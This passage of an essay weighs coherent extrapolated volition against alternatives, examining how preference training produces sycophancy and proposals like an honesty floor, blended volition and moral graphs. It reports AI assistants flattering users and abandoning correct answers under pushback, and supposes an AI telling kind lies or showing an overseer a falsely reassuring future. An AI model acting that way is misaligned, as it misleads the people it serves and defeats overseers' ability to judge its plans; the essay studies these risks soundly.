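*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit. An AI can combine thousands of opinions, but most people don't have time to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This is closer to CEV, because the AI would have to predict how each person would respond to an argument as well as how they would vote. But people learn nothing when a representative changes its mind for them, whereas a Republican who changed her mind in Dallas had heard the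 arguments herself and could explain her reasons when she got home.

### How people's ratings train a language model

People rating an AI's answers usually choose between two of them quickly, without the time to think that deliberation gives. Developers have trained AI on a very large number of these choices. This is the main real case in which an AI has learned what to do from pooled approval, so it bears on the critics' worry that approval isn't a reliable guide to truth.

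Training usually has three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It is then trained on examples of requests with suitable answers, which is called instruction tuning. The last stage uses people's ratings through a reward model, whose scores guide further training.

Developers also limit how far this last stage can move the model from where it began. Halpern and colleagues give the result for the ideal case, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to

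old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β determines how strongly training favors high scores. If it is large, a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model's answers. Suppose a flattering answer and a frank one start out equally likely, and 59% of raters prefer the flattering one. Under the standard formula for predicting choices, the flattering answer scores higher by ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. If β is 5, training makes the flattering answer e^(5 × 0.36), or about 6, times as likely as the frank one, so the model gives it about 86% of the time.

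Raters have understandable reasons to prefer flattery. A rater who asks whether a clinic's remedy works often doesn't know the answer, and checking takes longer than rating. It is also nicer to read that the remedy is a sensible choice than that it failed its trials. The rater moves on after choosing, so she never finds out whether the advice would have harmed her.

### From flattery to withdrawal

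Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five of the AI assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In the hardest cases, when a user believed a common misconception, the training signal favored the sycophantic answer nearly half the time. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another test of whether models stick to the truth under pressure, summarizes these findings.

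In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem, but it does show that users can approve of a model in testing that soon has to be withdrawn.

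### Measuring the raters

By late 2026 researchers had better evidence about how much of this comes from raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since agreeing with someone is fine when they are right. They used an AI to grade answers from three collections of human ratings, after checking that its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative.

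| Collection of ratings | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The example above also used 59%, so even this modest preference could matter if training exaggerated it. But agreement was correct in many of the table's cases, and a model that learned only from those would be right to agree. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest in those cases.

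Agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena lets members of the public vote for the answer they like. HH-RLHF paid workers to imagine that they had made the request themselves, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on who the raters are, what examples they see and what they have to judge. They suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed.

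Their definition leaves open a central question in this dispute. The grader classifies religious claims as unsuitable for empirical checks, so an AI that assured Nimal he would be reborn would probably not count as sycophantic, even if it had told his skeptical neighbor the opposite.

### Where the flattery enters

Raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, another how often it shared the user's opinion on subjects such as politics, and the third how much it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives each score just before and just after training on preferences, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

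| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning, and Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training text may contribute more to it than the public's taste. The models are small, and instruction data can include answers from older models trained on people's ratings, so people's preferences may still have an indirect influence. Even so, the results seriously weaken the simple explanation that AIs learn to flatter because people reward it.

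The results also show that training can reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers 65.9% of the time after its first stage of training and 42.6% after its last, but the rate at which it shared users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.7%. A developer who looked only at how often it abandoned correct answers would have thought the model was becoming more independent.

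People's good values can also produce sycophancy. Developers sometimes replace human raters with an AI judge, which scores answers according to written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 admirable values that might mislead such a judge, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model under judges that either emphasized or played down these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points relative to playing them down. The effect is modest, and values chosen at random sometimes had the opposite effect. But supportiveness could easily win agreement under CEV, because almost nobody opposes it. If an AI pursued it without an equally strong wish for honesty, people might hear less of the truth even though nobody had chosen that.

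Adding a description of the user immediately before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. So the AI with the most information about Nimal may also be the most likely to tell him he is right. CEV would need an extremely detailed model of each person, but it would use the model to find out what they want, not to please them in conversation.

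All of these figures depend on how sycophancy is defined. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers, even though flattery happens between people. An answer that a grader considers fawning may seem like ordinary kindness to a grieving widow.

### Ratings and considered wishes

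A defender of CEV can reply that ratings record people's present reactions, not their extrapolated wishes. The rater who chose the pleasant answer about the remedy made the same kind of mistake Fred made in asking for box A. If she knew that the remedy had failed its trials, she would choose the other answer. Yang and colleagues even cite research in which people demanded truthfulness of AI more often than anything else. If people ask for truth and then reward flattery, CEV should follow what they ask for, at least when they wish they lived up to it.

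This reply deals with most of the evidence about factual flattery. The deliberative poll partly supports the reply, since people's opinions changed a good deal when they had time, information and opponents to talk to.

The reply is less effective against flattery about a person's own conduct, because the problem may not be a missing fact. A man who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother could know what both said and how his brother felt, and still prefer to be told he was right. More self-knowledge might change that preference, but we can't tell from the ratings.

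Ignorance is also unlikely to fully explain the differences between the three collections of ratings. Mistaken moral claims gained support in one collection and lost it in another, partly because the raters were answering different questions. Programmers would also have to choose which question an extrapolated person answers. The same well-informed person could choose differently when asked "Which answer do you like?" than when asked "Which answer should everyone get?"

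Nobody has records of what people want after a million years of thought, so an AI that predicts such wishes would have to learn from what people say and choose now. The obvious way to check its predictions is to ask people whether they seem right, but that would reward the AI for predictions that people like. If it told Nimal that a wiser Nimal would still believe in rebirth, he would probably give it a good rating.

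## Proposals that fix truth-seeking in advance

An AI trained to earn Nimal's approval has a reason to tell him he will be reborn. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) would stop it from saying so without evidence, whatever Nimal or anyone else wanted. Other alternatives to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) settle less in advance. They weigh evidence against popularity, favor the values people judge wiser, or let groups keep different standards.

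### A floor that no wish can override

Kazeev and Phan want AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and they tie each requirement to something other than people's approval. Competence depends on whether the AI's advice works, for example whether its business plan produces a business. For accuracy, they suggest scoring the AI's forecasts. Honesty requires its statements to match the probabilities it calculates internally. Lawfulness means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, so the AI should not fabricate evidence or help someone pay a bribe.

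A well-designed score makes honest forecasting the best policy. Suppose an event has probability p, the AI says q, and its penalty is the square of its error. On average the penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. If a clinic's remedy has a 2% chance of working, an AI that says 2% can expect a penalty of about 0.02. One that pleases the clinic by saying 60% can expect about 0.36.

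This works less well for reincarnation, because nobody can check after Nimal's death whether he came back. The AI could make related forecasts that people can check, such as whether a child who claims to remember a past life will know things about a dead stranger that she had no way of learning. If such children usually didn't, an accurate AI would say that the evidence for rebirth is weak. But telling Nimal otherwise wouldn't directly lower the AI's score.

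The floor still allows people to want rebirth. Kazeev and Phan let AI adapt to people's values when no outside benchmark shows which side is right and neither side requires the AI to break the floor. Their examples include individualism against collectivism and growth against conservation. Whether a second life is worth having seems a similar question. The AI could therefore help a family plan a Buddhist funeral, or even work on a technology for living again, but it could not tell the family as fact that their grandfather will return.

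The four requirements can conflict. Kazeev and Phan make competence the goal and treat the other three as limits on how the AI may pursue it. They cite research suggesting that people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects help keep them motivated. An AI graded only on results would learn this, and it might exaggerate a drug's benefits so that patients kept taking it, or tell a slow runner that she was sure to finish a marathon so that she kept training. Because honesty is a limit rather than one term in a sum, no benefit can outweigh it, however large. The AI may choose what to emphasize and when to raise it, as a tactful doctor would, and it may decline to answer, but it may not say anything it believes is false.

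CEV contains no such limit, and Kazeev and Phan call it "volitional all the way down". If idealized humanity approved of some well-meant lies, an AI running CEV would tell them. This could easily happen with the widow who expects to meet her husband again, since her better-informed self might want the AI to reassure her.

Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goals. They compare these to the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, such as rights and income, which people want whatever else they want. This resembles the argument that Fred needs to know which box holds the diamond whatever he plans to do with it, and it has the same gap. The usefulness of honesty gives the AI no reason to be honest with the widow when a lie would serve her better.

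Trust is a better reason. Suppose 80 of 100 patients will recover. If the AI gives good news only to those 80, they can rely on it completely. If everyone knows that it also gives good news to 10 of the other 20 out of kindness, a patient who hears it has only an 89% chance of recovering (80/90). The lie comforts ten people but makes the eighty who will recover less sure. Well-informed people might still accept that trade, in which case CEV would allow a lie that the floor forbids.

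A more basic limitation of the floor is that it governs what an AI says and does, while the worry about CEV is mostly about people. People could have a perfectly accurate AI and never ask it about anything that mattered to them. The floor would at least stop the AI from writing school textbooks that taught rebirth as fact, which might slow people's loss of interest in evidence.

The commitment to truth-seeking is also less firm in practice than it first appears. Kazeev and Phan expect users to abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch, so they ask only that its standard of integrity be higher than the surrounding society's, and that developers tighten it as institutions allow. Their AI would draft the pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If people grew less honest, developers would face more pressure to relax the standard just when it was most needed. Some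 governments also require AI models to endorse particular claims, and Kazeev and Phan say developers must then obey or leave the market.

### Evidence as one test among several

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* also includes evidence in its design, but only as one criterion alongside consistency, compactness and closeness to people's own views.

A preference for short descriptions could protect truth-seeking in a way that agreement does not. "Believe what the evidence supports" is shorter than the same rule with exceptions for the afterlife, one's brother and one's favorite remedy, so an AI with this preference would have a reason to keep the general rule even if people agreed only on rules for particular subjects. However, the preference would not rule out "believe what comforts you," which is also short.

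To see how much the weights matter, suppose the AI compares two sets that are equally compact and consistent and differ only in whether they include rebirth. The scores are invented.

| Set | Closeness to people's views | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| With rebirth | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Without rebirth | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If evidence has weight w and closeness has weight 1 − w, the AI leaves out rebirth when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w

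which means when w is above about 22%. Goertzel also considers using no weights and looking for a Pareto optimum, a set that no other set beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. Both sets here qualify, so somebody would still have to choose.

Even the closeness score depends on how the AI averages the distances. Suppose the set with rebirth is at distance 1 from 70 people and 5 from 30 others, while the set without it is at distance 3 from the 70 and 1 from the 30. An ordinary average gives 2.2 with rebirth and 2.4 without, so the AI would judge the set with rebirth closer to people's views. If it instead takes the square root of the average squared distance, it gets about 2.9 and 2.6, and would judge the set without rebirth closer. Squaring gives more influence to people who are far from the result, such as devout opponents of rebirth.

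Goertzel considers these free settings a strength because different groups could argue for different ones. He suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone described it as precisely, and he is probably right, since whether the evidence rule survives under CEV could depend on how heavily the AI counts opposition. But the public would find an argument over w much harder to follow than one over rebirth.

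One of his optional refinements would considerably weaken this protection. It would let the AI choose its measure of evidence partly by how closely the measure resembles the ones people use. If most people count a vivid dream about a dead relative as evidence, the AI would be more likely to choose a measure that counts it too, which would make the measure a weaker check on popular beliefs.

Goertzel wants the AI to search for a whole set of beliefs at once, which avoids the drift he found when repairing beliefs one at a time. But a search for sets close to a person's current beliefs can preserve a mistake that fits well with the others. Ruwan's beliefs in rebirth, karma and merit support one another, so if a fact from his biology lessons contradicts all three, the nearest consistent set probably keeps them and drops the fact. The evidence criterion would have to be strong enough to reverse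 that.

Coherent Blended Volition, Goertzel's later version, needs every contributor's approval. According to LessWrong's entry on it, people would develop the blend together, using tools such as the internet, whereas in CEV software does the extrapolation.

Nimal and his skeptical neighbor might blend their views into the belief that something of each person lives on in the people they loved. Both could accept this without settling whether anyone is reborn. The neighbor could veto a blend that taught rebirth as fact, and Nimal could veto one that called it false. Such vetoes become unworkable in a large group. If each person independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a blend, 1,000 people would all accept it about 37% of the time, and 10,000 people almost never would.

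### More weight for wiser views

Samantha Atkins suggested to Yudkowsky that the best goal for humanity might be one that only a few people hold. He objected that programmers who defined wisdom would take over "by proxy". He also said that he disliked weighting votes by wisdom at all, though humanity's extrapolated wishes could adopt such weights by majority. He added that if the wisest people alive were not wise enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

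Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried another way to find wiser views without choosing wise people. They asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to judge values. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and summarized the answer on a "values card".

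A criterion counts as a value only if the person cares about it for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the wish for quiet expresses a value. Respect for evidence can be a value in this sense. One sample card, "Epistemic Humility", describes someone who notices doubts about a claim and takes satisfaction in revising a belief when the evidence goes against it.

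GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a character moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser than an old one in a given situation if a person who has learned the new value no longer needs the old one. The new value might capture what really mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else. The researchers linked two values whenever a majority agreed that the character had become wiser, which produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

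They ranked the values with PageRank, a method that search engines have used to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit for beating another value that ranks highly. Suppose people considering how to talk to a mourner judge "comfort" wiser than three lesser values, and "gentle candor" wiser than comfort. Comfort has three links in its favor and candor has only one, but with the usual settings PageRank scores candor about 13% higher. That result depends on a single story, and comfort would win if the story had not persuaded a majority that candor was wiser.

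In the trial, women who had considered an abortion expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is some evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming experts first, though it comes from one value on one subject. It is less clear whose experience would be relevant to the question of what happens after death.

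Afterward, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. That is a point in favor of the process, but it doesn't show that the top values were wise. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to good storytelling, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A useful test would be to show some people the reverse story, in which a character moves from candor to comfort. If majorities approved of both changes, the graph would be weak evidence of which value was wiser.

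Nimal's belief in rebirth would probably never appear in the graph. The interviewer would ask what he attends to when he acts on the belief, and his card might describe patience, or kindness to strangers who could once have been his relatives. Someone who doubts rebirth might well admire both. An AI that followed the graph would learn how to treat Nimal, but would need another source for what to say about whether people are reborn.

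*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes the approach further with "thick models of value", which record why people care about something. A simple ranking would show that Ruwan and Agnes both oppose longer lives, but a thick model would also show that he expects rebirth and she expects heaven, so the AI could see that their reasons conflict. Edelman and colleagues also want such models to distinguish changes of values that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. That might help an AI notice if people were gradually losing interest in evidence, even if nobody complained about it.

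These models are still mostly theoretical. Edelman and colleagues compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. Love of evidence and trust in revelation might both count as values, and nothing in the models would favor one over the other.

### Letting groups differ

Perhaps people don't need to share one set of values. Nimal's temple and the skeptics across the road could each have an AI that followed its own members' extrapolated wishes. The temple's AI might promote belief in rebirth, while the skeptics' AI might ignore it. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a similar split for disputes that are really about power. They expect these disputes to appear in a moral graph as circles, with each value judged wiser than the next, but found only one small circle in their trial.

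Yudkowsky discussed this idea with Christian Rovner, the questioner who thought some rights should hold whatever the majority wanted. Rovner wanted the people who believed in such a right to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would still impose an individualist arrangement on everyone, including people who preferred collective rules. Yudkowsky had once opposed even the slightest interference without consent, but had become unsure because he thought eliminating it would also eliminate much of human nature.

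Even this pluralist arrangement seems to need a minimal common rule about evidence, because children can't choose the community they grow up in. If Nimal's granddaughter would grow up to be a skeptic, she will still spend years in the temple's community before she can choose another. To protect her, somebody has to guarantee that she can hear opposing evidence and leave, and that guarantee has to apply to every community, including those that don't want it.

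In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues propose that each AI follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. An AI working for a pharmacist would have to say when a remedy had failed its trials, while one working for a Buddhist temple could explain what Buddhists believe about rebirth. People with very different aims could accept the standard for the pharmacist's AI because they all buy medicine.

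Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators may approve bad standards if they already hold them. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Officials and applicants who depend on bribes might agree on an AI that helps arrange them. Believers might likewise agree on a medical AI that recommends prayer instead of antibiotics. Roles also give little guidance for an AI that reshapes a whole society, because no existing profession does that job.

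### Whose value is it?

All of these proposals are open to the objection that people who value evidence are writing their own preferences into the AI, much as al-Qaeda programmers might write in the Qur'an. Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, which critics may call Western and post-Enlightenment. They answer that accuracy, unlike attitudes to gender roles or corruption, has an external test. Such a test lets an AI measure accuracy without polling anyone, but it doesn't show that accuracy should take priority over people's wishes, just as being able to measure height doesn't show that an AI should make people tall.

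Their stronger reply is that CEV already relies on accuracy and competence when it asks what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Edelman and colleagues support this on different grounds, pointing out that any method for improving people's preferences needs an outside standard, because preferences alone don't determine what counts as full information. Before an AI can extrapolate anyone, its programmers must decide that a clinical trial is better evidence about a remedy than the clinic's testimonials. So even if Agnes may prefer revelation to evidence, the AI will use evidence to work out what she wants.

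This reply covers the AI's own reasoning, but it is less clear that CEV needs the AI to be honest with people. An AI could work out what people want and provide it while lying to them. But then Yudkowsky's main safeguard, the Last Judge, would be unreliable. The judge can veto only the future that the AI shows him, and an AI that tells kind lies might show him a more reassuring future than the one it expects. So the AI has to be honest with at least the judge, even if humanity's extrapolated wishes would permit deceiving him.

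Ordinary people's respect for evidence is harder to defend in this way, because an AI could run CEV for people who had none. However, Yudkowsky wants people's direct votes to eventually replace the AI's models, and people could not safely take over without some ability to judge evidence. The programmers therefore have a reason to preserve this ability that doesn't depend on their own love of truth. This reason would justify teaching Nimal's granddaughter how medical trials work, but not forcing Nimal to give up his belief in rebirth.

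Kazeev and Phan also deny that the floor represents only a minority. They describe it as an anchor to people's most universal aspirations, and say that users rank honesty among the qualities they most want in AI. If they are right, CEV would probably choose honesty anyway, and the floor would mainly protect people against errors in the extrapolation. But a floor can also contain errors, which is why Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They would still have to decide who could change it. An early mistake might last as long as the AI if nobody could, but letting a majority remove honesty would make the floor depend on agreement.
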